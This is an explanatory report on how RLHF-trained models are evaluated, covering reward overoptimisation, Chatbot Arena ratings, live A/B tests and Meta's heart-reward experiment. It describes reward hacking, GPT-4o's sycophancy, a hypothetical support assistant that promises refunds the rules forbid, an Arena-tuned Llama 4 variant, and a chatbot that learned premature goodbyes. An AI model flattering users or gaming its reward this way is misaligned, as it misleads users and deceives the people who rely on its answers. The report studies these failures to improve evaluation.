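# Testing RLHF-trained models in real-world use: methods, measurements and limits

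## From training to release: what is tested and in what order

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that score highly on a signal learned from human preferences. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, but it is best known for helping turn large language models from programs that merely continued a passage into assistants that answer questions. A model can score highly in training and still work poorly for the people who use it, so developers test it, first on fixed sets of prompts and eventually with real users.

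### How RLHF produces a model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps of the standard recipe, as used for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. First, a team of 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained an existing language model to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked alternative answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which should be higher for answers that people would prefer. In the last step, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them in place of human judges, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more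 probable.

The mathematics is short. In the version that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used, the reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores so that σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ is the logistic function, matches the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B. A gap of one point then corresponds to a 73% chance that the rater picks A, and a gap of two points to 88%. During reinforcement learning the language model maximises

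*r*(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to answer y for prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that it gave before this step began. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets its weight.

Suppose an online shop trains a support assistant this way, using the star ratings customers leave at the end of a chat. Customers give five stars when the assistant solves their problem, but many also do so when it apologises warmly and promises a refund, whether or not the shop's rules allow one. A reward model fitted to the ratings scores both kinds of reply highly, and reinforcement learning makes both more common.

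### Why the reward cannot be the final test

Rising average reward during training is almost no evidence that the shop's assistant is good, because training selected for behaviour that raises reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far the two can come apart. Human ratings cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. From those labels they trained smaller proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised a language model against each proxy. The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Under reinforcement learning the gold score followed

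R = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to each setup. The curve turns downward at d = e^(a/b − 1). Nothing in the proxy score marks that point, so a developer who watches only the reward will train straight past it.

Stiennon and colleagues found a pattern similar to Gao's when they asked people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. Both results show a rise followed by a decline, but neither locates the peak for a present-day assistant, because Gao's curves come from a simulation without people and the human result comes from one task and an early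 version of the reward model.

Scoring the finished model on prompts it never saw in training helps against overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, but not against over-optimisation. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of his online course on RLHF that an over-optimised model has become better at earning reward on new prompts as well as old ones, but the reward no longer matches what users want. Fresh human ratings help more. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b·d·log k to the gold score. Going from one round to two therefore gains as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports an analysis by Wolf and colleagues that also found slower over-optimisation and diminishing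 gains.

Presentation accounts for much of the gap. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined small language models after 600 steps of reinforcement learning and found that a typical answer contained about 16 headers and bold phrases and 15 list markers. When they removed this formatting and kept every other character, the reward fell by 0.485 standard deviations. Length has a similar effect. Stiennon's team had people edit summaries to improve them. When the improved version was shorter, human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

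### The stages of one release

Some introductory accounts of RLHF add a last stage called system testing, in which the developer puts the model before users, analyses its "predictions" and judges its "efficiency". A prediction here is any output, such as a reply to a customer or a refund that the assistant issues through the shop's software, rather than a forecast or a reward model's estimate of which answer a rater would choose. Efficiency means how well the deployed model does its job, so an assistant that answers instantly and cheaply with the wrong returns policy is inefficient in this sense. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists more specific requirements for such testing, namely human judgments on material kept out of training, adversarial prompts, safety tests and checks on calibration, which is how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

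Companies seldom publish the whole sequence. OpenAI did so in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) because it had just withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that made its ChatGPT chatbot flatter and validate users excessively. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found OpenAI's earlier explanation thin, compared the new one to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The table shows the process as of May 2025.

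| Stage | Question it answers | Who sees the outputs | Power to block a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | How good is the model at maths, coding, chat and general usefulness? | Mainly automated scoring, on fixed datasets | Counted in the decision |
| Expert spot checks | Does it feel helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour? | Experienced model designers inside the company | Advisory; managers could overrule them |
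| Safety evaluations | Can a malicious user do direct harm with it? How does it answer on suicide or health? | Safety staff and automated tests | Yes, though results on hallucination and deception mostly served to track progress |
| Red teaming (frontier models and risky new products) | Can people who set out to break it succeed? | Testers inside and outside the company | Yes, as part of the safety review |
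| Small A/B test | Do users like it and keep using it? | A small number of users; OpenAI reads aggregate figures | Counted in the decision |
| Full rollout | How does it behave across all users and uses? | Everyone | None, since the launch is under way |
| Monitoring | Do early usage and feedback point to a fault? | Users, and staff who follow the signals | Can trigger a rollback |
| Rollback | Does the previous model remove the fault? | Everyone, now on the old model | Ends the launch |

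OpenAI lists the checks before the A/B test by category. The only firm rule about their order is that the safety checks come before any ordinary user can use the model.

Suppose the shop's assistant has learned to give in when customers complain. A customer asks to return opened headphones, which the rules forbid. The assistant refuses at first, but promises a refund after the customer complains. It would pass an offline evaluation with a fixed list of 500 single policy questions, because its first answer is correct and the list includes no complaints. A member of staff who argued with it for ten minutes would probably notice the problem. Safety evaluations would miss it because they look for dangerous advice or leaked addresses. A red team might find it if someone thought to ask for money.

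In the A/B test, the shop gives the new assistant to a few randomly chosen customers and compares their ratings with those of customers who still have the old one. The new assistant gets higher ratings. The customer with the headphones gives it five stars immediately and learns only a week later that no refund is coming, so the test records the fault as an improvement. Monitoring could reveal the fault once disputes reach the accounts department, but by then every customer has the new assistant. The shop can roll back to the old model, but it must still decide whether to keep the promises the new one made.

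The example shows the difference between offline and live testing. An offline evaluation is repeatable, puts no user at risk and lets a developer compare two models on identical prompts, but someone has to choose those prompts beforehand and can choose badly. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts that OpenAI's customers sent, 45.6% asked the model to generate text and only 3.5% asked it to classify something. They concluded that public language datasets did not reflect how people used their models. In live testing, the prompts come from users, and the data include users' responses to the answers. The developer gives up control and usually detail. OpenAI's A/B tests collected thumbs up or down, choices between two answers and patterns of use, none of which records whether an answer was true.

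Speed matters in the final stages. OpenAI completed the GPT-4o rollout in two days and watched usage and feedback for two more. It changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night as a stopgap, then needed about 24 hours for the full rollback. Afterwards the company committed to treating behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models before release.

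### Tracing a fault back to RLHF

The shop cannot tell from watching the assistant at work whether the star ratings caused its false promises, because present-day models go through several kinds of training. The RLHF Book, the online textbook that accompanies Lambert's course, lists imitation of example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers such as mathematics. According to OpenAI, even the reinforcement learning in ChatGPT uses many signals at once: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's rules, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals affect the result.

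OpenAI also tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into one update. In the GPT-4o case, each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company's early assessment was that each "may have played a part" in the model's sycophancy once they were combined. One suspect was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Another was the memory feature, which lets the chatbot draw on a user's earlier conversations and doesn't change the reward. OpenAI's assessment was tentative even though it had the training records. The commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reports John Pressman's point that outsiders, without those records, can only reason backwards from the results.

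Firmly attributing a fault to one part of training requires an experiment that changes only that part, which takes a lot of work. Wang and colleagues retrained copies of a reward model on the same 5,997 pairs of answers, altering only the labels so that a copy would value a feature such as headers more or less than before. A "placebo" copy kept the original values. They then did 54 reinforcement-learning runs from six starting models and compared each altered copy with the placebo. The language model had 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They note that a single run takes hundreds of hours of processor time, so teams test most changes to a reward model on short runs or not at all. A fault found in use is therefore only weak evidence about RLHF as a method, though it is good evidence about the deployed system.

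### The argument over gradual release

One reason to release a model in steps is that testing before release cannot find every problem. OpenAI says that it cannot predict every issue, and that real-world use helps it spot problems with subtle matters such as tone. This is plausible given the scale of use. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawn update, reports 500 million users a week, in every culture and context, and no panel of testers resembles that population. Releasing in steps also limits the damage. If the shop starts with one customer in a hundred, a habit that would have produced 500 false promises in a week produces about five.

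The shop made those five customers, who wanted to return some headphones, test subjects in an experiment they may not know about, and they bear its risks. For an assistant that people consult about their health or a crisis at home, the risks are more serious than a lost refund, and a rollback does not undo the effects of advice that someone has already followed.

Consent partly addresses this concern. Ouyang's team drew its prompts from a trial interface that repeatedly notified users that OpenAI could train on their data, and the team excluded data from customers' live products. The planned alpha phase goes further because people choose to join it. But volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, so testing on them is less informative about other users than testing on a random sample. Defenders of gradual release can also argue that skipping the small test protects nobody, because launching to all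 users at once is the same experiment with more subjects.

The disagreement is largely about whether the developer could have found the fault without users. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* argues that sycophancy was one of the most likely failures and not hard to write a test for, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* concludes that OpenAI released the update prematurely, after publicly promising "rigorous measurement". OpenAI says it had discussed the risk but had no test for it in the release process, so the criticism seems fair. The criticism does not apply to faults that nobody has thought of, because no one can write a test for them in advance. For those faults, releasing an update to a few users, with close monitoring and a quick way to roll it back, is easier to defend than releasing it to all users.

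## People comparing answers: ratings on real prompts and public voting

Before customers depend on a model, a developer can show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. RLHF already trains on such choices, but in a test, new people judge the finished model's answers directly, which can reveal where the reward model misjudged human preferences. The test will still miss mistakes that people themselves make when comparing answers.

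### From choices to a rating

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known public ranking of language models. The ranking uses people's choices between answers rather than grades because a large crowd will not share one grading standard.

The basic result is a win rate. Suppose the online shop takes 200 customer questions, has its old and new assistants answer each one, and asks staff to choose the better answer. They prefer the new assistant's answer 120 times and the old one's 64 times, and call the other 16 ties. Counting a tie as half a win gives the new assistant 128 wins out of 200, or 64%.

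That figure depends on the opponent. Winning 64% against a poor assistant may be less impressive than winning 45% against an excellent one, and 400 models form almost 80,000 pairs, too many to compare thoroughly. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gets round both problems by giving each model a single rating R and assuming that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

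A computer then finds the ratings that make the observed votes most probable. The formula is the same logistic function that the reward model uses, but in different units. A gap of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten (*What Wins a Vote?*, 2026). With a gap of 100 points, the higher-rated model's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) = 0.64, so it should win 64% of the time, as *RSI Arena* (2026) also reports. The shop's new assistant is therefore about 100 points better than its old one.

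If the old assistant is in turn rated 100 points above a competitor's, the formula predicts that the new one will beat the competitor's 76% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Real preferences may not fit the formula. A model that writes good code but bad letters can beat one rival and lose to another in a pattern that a single score per model can't reproduce.

### How OpenAI judged InstructGPT

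The InstructGPT evaluation of 2022 was an early comparison of models' answers to real prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI's API, the service through which programmers use its models, and tested only on prompts from customers they had excluded from the training data. The contractors who had supplied the training data judged the answers. They had passed a screening test that covered, among other things, spotting harmful answers. They had put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They compared each model's answers with those of a common baseline, rated each answer from 1 to 7, and marked specific faults.

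In direct comparisons, the raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time (±3 points). They preferred it 71% of the time (±4) when GPT-3 received a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. On the 400-point scale, these rates correspond to gaps of about 300 and 155 points. Raters even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the prompt, InstructGPT models made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

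The team checked for two possible biases in the comparison. The contractors might have favoured a model trained on their own tastes, so the team hired a second group who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The prompts might also have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for early versions of it, so the team repeated the test with prompts sent to GPT-3. The results changed little. Individual choices were still noisy. Pairs of the original contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, and pairs of the new ones on 77.3%.

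The larger weakness is that none of these raters was the customer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who reads only the prompt may misjudge what its writer wanted. They also stopped asking whether answers were "potentially harmful", because the raters had to guess how someone would use them. A contractor reading the shop assistant's reply to a complaint could judge its tone and clarity, but could not know whether the shop could afford the promised refund.

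### Chatbot Arena and its ranking

On Chatbot Arena, a site open to anyone that the research group LMSYS launched in April 2023, the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor types a prompt, sees answers from "Model A" and "Model B", can continue the conversation, and then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. About 77% of the conversations were in English, and conversations averaged only 1.3 turns.

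The operators fit Bradley–Terry ratings to the votes and calculate a confidence interval for each rating. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so models with ratings too close to tell apart can share a rank. Chiang and colleagues report that the crowd's votes agree well with those of expert raters.

The project has since become a company, called LMArena until it was renamed Arena in 2026. Arena claims more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes across all its rankings, which now cover images, video and software as well as text. The text ranking used more than 7.9 million votes for 394 models on 21 August 2026, according to *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, a report by the Iranian news agency Mehr News. The scores in the table are for the week of 9–15 November and come from *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology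 site IT之家. The table adds the win rate that the formula predicts for the leader.

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Leader's expected win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1526 ±10 | 4,273 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1522 ±5 | 20,779 | 50.6% |
| 3 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511 ±6 | 12,696 | 52% |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 1497 ±5 | 26,806 | 54% |
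| 24 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 1485 ±10 | 3,995 | 56% |

The top two models are tied within the margin of error. Even the model in 24th place should win about 44 of every 100 votes against the leader, so a headline about a new number one may describe a difference most users would never notice.

In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and since 12 May it has counted those votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that those voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena now estimates both biases and subtracts them. Mehr News reports that in 2026 Arena also added, alongside the preference score, a factuality measure that extracts claims from answers and checks them.

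### Private testing and unequal exposure

The most damaging criticism came from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), who examined 2 million comparisons and 243 models in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that some companies tested many unreleased variants on the site and published a score only for the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 such variants before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also enters models in the ranking, and they disclose this connection.

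Testing many variants and publishing the best score inflates the result, because the highest of several noisy measurements is, on average, too high. To demonstrate this, the Cohere team submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The team also simulated the gain from picking the best variant, but the paper gives figures that are hard to reconcile, with about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another.

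LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of this. It argues that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, and that the simulated gains depend on a spread between variants that the researchers chose arbitrarily. The company estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It says its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and is open to every developer. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes.

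The estimate of 11 points is plausible if luck is the only factor. In the November table, a score based on about 4,000 votes has a margin of ±10, which implies a standard error of about 5 points if the margin is a 95% interval. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants would then score about 2.25 standard errors, or 11 points, too high. But a developer's variants also differ in how well they please Arena's voters, and those differences do not shrink with more votes. LMArena considers this a benefit because the site has helped the developer find its best model, but that is true only if the voters' favourite is also the better model.

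The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* reports that Meta acknowledged entering a version of Llama 4 optimised for the LMArena ranking, and that the ordinary version did much worse. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, shows the optimised version answering "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis, without giving the time. Willison objected that Arena's first public reply to Singh and colleagues' paper did not address the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide all but one score. Publishing every variant's score, as Singh and colleagues recommend, would let readers account for this selection.

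The paper also criticizes LMArena for showing some developers' models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. Each appearance can also give the developer a real user's prompt. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. LMArena replies that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That is a reasonable policy for a popular website, but it departs from the rule in Chiang's paper, which was to choose the pair of models that would most reduce uncertainty.

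Singh and colleagues tested whether the extra data could help by raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and 500 fixed prompts, so the experiment does not measure any gain with human voters. The experiment does show that a developer can train for Arena's kind of prompt, especially since the same training brought little benefit on other tasks.

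### When two votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes they could remove to change the leader. In an older Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two (0.003%) was enough to move one version of GPT-4 past another into first place. In both votes, the version originally in second place had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such a loss is very unlikely under the Bradley–Terry model, so it lowers a rating more than a loss to a close rival does.

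This is a worst case, because the researchers searched for the most influential votes, and losing two at random would almost never matter. The two leaders were also nearly tied. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games similarly changed the top team in basketball ratings. These results are a good reason to ignore the order of models with close scores, but they do not show that a model 200 points ahead leads by chance.

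Better questions and judges seem to make rankings more stable. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert raters, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes (2.74%) to change the leader. Deliberate manipulation is a more practical worry than missing votes. Huang and colleagues cite Min and colleagues, who showed that a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of Arena's ranking.

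### Length and style

Voters tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting, as reward models do. In August 2024, some users wondered why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high on Chatbot Arena and Claude so low. The ranking changed when Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang adjusted for length and formatting in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, published that month.

Their correction, called style control, adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

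P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z)

Here β is a model's strength, z lists the differences between the two answers in length and in numbers of headers, list items and bold phrases, and γ holds the weight of each feature. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) measures the length difference as (length_A − length_B)/(length_A + length_B), so an answer of 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) against one of 200 gives 0.5. Fitting the strengths and weights together to the votes gives corrected ratings that estimate which model people would prefer if all the answers had the same style.

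Length had the largest effect of the features in that analysis. *RSI Arena* lists a weight of 0.249 for length from Arena's 2024 votes, and found 0.169 and 0.394 in two stages of its own voting. The interval for the lower figure includes zero, so the strength of the bias probably varies with the voters and the models. In *VisionArena* (2024), which covers conversations about images, style mattered most for captions, perhaps because voters had little else to compare when both descriptions were adequate. Some models with unusually long answers fell sharply after the correction.

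Style control has been Arena's default since May 2025, but it corrects only for features that someone has thought to measure. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added controls for emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that also corrects for loading time. *compar:IA* (2026), about the French government's arena, warns that voters may mistake a fast reply for a reliable one and that some may not read both answers.

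Correcting for style can also remove real differences in quality. An answer may be longer because it covers an exception that the shorter one missed. *MedArena* (2026), where clinicians vote, counts citing sources as a style feature, but for a doctor who wants to check a dose, a real citation is part of the substance. *What Wins a Vote?* therefore warns against reading a style-controlled score as a measure of skill alone.

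### What a preference leaves out

A vote records which of two answers one person preferred just after reading them. Votes are useful evidence about clarity, tone and whether the model understood the request, all of which are hard to score automatically. They also provide more information than a thumbs-up from a live user, who usually has no second answer to compare.

Ratings built from such votes measure only how models compare with each other. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would not change the predicted win rates, so if every model became equally more likely to invent refund policies, the ranking could stay the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that voters' standards have risen as models have improved, which makes win rates from different years hard to compare.

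Voters also cannot penalise an error they do not notice. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave raters deliberately flawed answers, and the raters judged factual errors less harshly than brevity or bad grammar. Surge AI checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the winning answer had invented a quotation from *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI benefits commercially if people distrust crowd votes, so its percentage deserves caution, but anyone can check an example like that one. A later section describes laboratory experiments that test directly whether training can make wrong answers more convincing.

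Other faults appear only after the vote, and a customer who preferred the answer promising a refund on the headphones cannot take that vote back. Rare harms may not appear at all. If a model gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations, the 4,273 votes behind November's leading score would probably include no example of it. If an example did appear and the voter recognised it, it would count as one lost comparison, with no extra weight for the danger.

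## Randomised tests on live users

Users in an A/B test are usually just trying to get something done, whereas Arena's visitors know they are judging models. The test randomly assigns each user the old or the new model, so the two groups, if large, will be nearly alike in every other way. A difference in behaviour too big for chance to explain must therefore come from the change of model.

### Setting up the test

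If the online shop wants to test its new support assistant this way, it has to make several decisions before the first customer sees the assistant.

A shop comparing two assistants must choose the unit of randomisation. It could assign a model at random to each message, each chat or each customer. Most companies randomise by customer, because a customer's impressions of one assistant would affect how they respond to the other, and because retention is only meaningful for a customer who stays with one assistant. The unit is sometimes larger than a single customer. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) mentions companies whose policies forbid giving people in the same organisation different versions.

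The shop also needs one main metric, such as the share of answers that get a thumbs-down. If the assistants were equally good and the shop tracked 20 unrelated metrics, on average one would look significant at the 5% level by chance.

Other metrics act as guardrails, which must not get worse even if the main metric improves. Microsoft's experimentation team recommends computing a core set of metrics in every test, covering user satisfaction, guardrails, engagement and data quality. A live test of a support assistant in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) shows why several metrics are useful. The new version offered to connect users to a human in 2.03% of its English responses, down from 9.43%. This could mean that it was solving more problems or that it was preventing people who needed help from reaching a human. The rate at which users reached a human barely changed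 (8.56% before, 8.20% after), which makes the second explanation less likely.

Finally, the shop sets the test's duration and a stopping rule. A duration of whole weeks is best, since weekend customers differ from weekday ones. The stopping rule states when the test ends, what result would justify a launch, and what level of harm would end the test early.

### What the metrics stand for

Users rarely say whether an answer helped them, so developers infer this from what users do. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) defines several such measures for Chai, an app for chatting with fictional characters. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) does the same for Meta's character chatbots, and *SkillChain* (2026) for a shopping assistant.

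| Measure | What developers read into it | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up, thumbs down or a heart | Satisfaction with one answer | Mood, politeness, and where in the conversation the answer comes |
| Choice between two answers shown side by side | Which answer the user prefers | Length and formatting |
| Retry rate (share of answers that users ask the model to regenerate) | Dissatisfaction | Curiosity about what else the model might write |
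| Conversation length | Interest | A model that needs five attempts to answer |
| Time on the page, and whether the user scrolls to the end | Attention | A long or confusing answer |
| Retention (share of users who come back after a set time) | Lasting value | Habit, dependence, or the lack of an alternative |

Users give explicit feedback rarely and unevenly. On Chai, 84.3% of star ratings were the maximum of four, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. Nie and colleagues found that users tended to skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asked a clarifying question and to give it when they received the final answer or at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. A model that answers quickly and ends with a warm goodbye therefore gets more approval than one that first checks what the user meant.

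Retention is closer to what a company wants, but it takes weeks to measure and changes very little. *SERM* (2026) reports a 0.0359% gain in 14-day retention (p = 0.0278) in a test of a language-model-based search system. If half of all users normally return, a test designed to detect a gain that small would need at least 31 million users in each group.

### How many users it takes

The required size follows from a short calculation. For a metric that is either yes or no on each answer, the difference between two groups of n answers has a standard error of about √(2p(1−p)/n), where p is the average rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, while raising a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is none, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Solving for n gives the rule of thumb in Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B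 Testing*:

n ≈ 16·p(1−p)/δ²

Suppose the new assistant raises the share of answers with a thumbs-down from 5% to 5.25%, or one extra thumbs-down per 400 answers. With p = 0.05 and δ = 0.0025, the shop needs about 122,000 answers in each group to detect this increase. Using the average of the two rates for p gives about 124,000.

If the new model doubles a serious harm from 1 to 2 per 100,000 turns, the average rate is 1.5 per 100,000 and δ is 1 per 100,000, so each group needs about 2.4 million turns. The developer would then expect 24 cases with the old model and 48 with the new one. This sample size also assumes that the developer's records capture every case. A service that handles a million turns a day and gives each group 1% of them would need 12 days for the thumbs-down test and 240 days for the harm test.

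Both figures are too low in practice, because turns from one user are not independent. An angry customer may give ten thumbs-down, which provide much less information than ratings from ten different users. If each user contributes m turns, and ρ is the correlation between turns from the same user, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten turns per user and a modest ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the thumbs-down test needs about 231,000 turns per group.

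Real users differ in how much they write, so Zhou and colleagues count users rather than turns. In their formula the number of users per group is about 16h/δ², where

h = Var(S − rN) / (mean of N)²

N is the number of turns a user took, S is the number of those turns that got the response in question, and r is the overall rate. The numerator measures how far individual users differ from the overall rate. A developer can estimate h from past data that cover the same length of time as the planned test. When Zhou and colleagues at Apple applied the method to a real experiment planned for one week, they found that it needed four weeks. In their simulations, planning as if sessions were independent made the sample too small. Having too few users raised the false-alarm rate from about 5% to 11.4%. Having too few sessions per user left that rate at about 5% but reduced the chance of detecting a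 real effect from 81% to 68%.

Early stages of a rollout usually fall short of these sizes. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* reports a first stage with 1,328 users on the old version and 1,346 on the new. The share of users who solved their problem without a human was 5.1 percentage points higher with the new version, with a 95% interval from −2 to +12. The gain shrank when more users joined. This is common because small tests produce large estimates in both directions and people remember the favourable ones.

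### Looking too early and stopping too soon

Most testing tools show results as they come in, which tempts people to stop as soon as the difference looks significant. The 5% false-alarm rate applies only if they check once, at the planned end. If the shop checks once a day for ten days and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, it has about a 19% chance of declaring one of two identical assistants better. Each check is another chance for random variation to produce a p-value that low, and by stopping, the shop never sees whether the difference would have disappeared.

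Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, define a p-value that stays valid no matter when the experimenter stops the test. If there is no real difference, the chance that it ever falls to 0.05 or below is at most 5%. Adobe built intervals with the same property into its commercial testing service, and Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, checked them on thousands of real experiments. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) compared ordinary and always-valid p-values in a simulated survey experiment, checking the results after every 10 respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. Ordinary p-values produced far too many false alarms, while the rate for always-valid p-values stayed below 5%. Always-valid methods give wider intervals at any given sample size, so a developer who can wait until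 the planned end does better with the ordinary test.

Stopping a test early is easier to justify when the new model is doing harm than when it is doing well. If a shop's new assistant starts promising refunds to everyone, the shop loses more by finishing the test than by stopping it on weak statistical evidence.

A short test can also mislead, even without peeking. Regular users notice a new model and may use it more than usual, or complain because it differs from the one they knew. Either reaction can fade within weeks. Effects can also build up. In a 30-day test on Chai, the gain in retention grew throughout. A one-week result therefore does not show whether an effect will grow or fade. Developers can plot the effect by days since each user first used the new model, or test separately on new users, who have not used the old one.

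### Optimising for hearts at Meta

The most informative published live test of a model trained on user approval comes from Meta. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to replies, which appear about once per 1,000 messages. The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. Users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. This doesn't show that hearted replies cause people to return, since people who enjoy chatbots probably both give more hearts and return more often.

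The team trained a reward model on a million replies to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on the predicted chance of a heart. In the live test, they randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, with at least a million prompts in each group.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
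|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate, live | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Score from the helpfulness reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes came from the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because users tend to give one as they leave. The model learned to say goodbye before the user had finished. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye and kept saying it as the gibberish continued.

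This did not show up in the heart rate; Han and colleagues found it by reading replies and counting words. The aggressive version clearly performed best on the main metric. The researchers also note that the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

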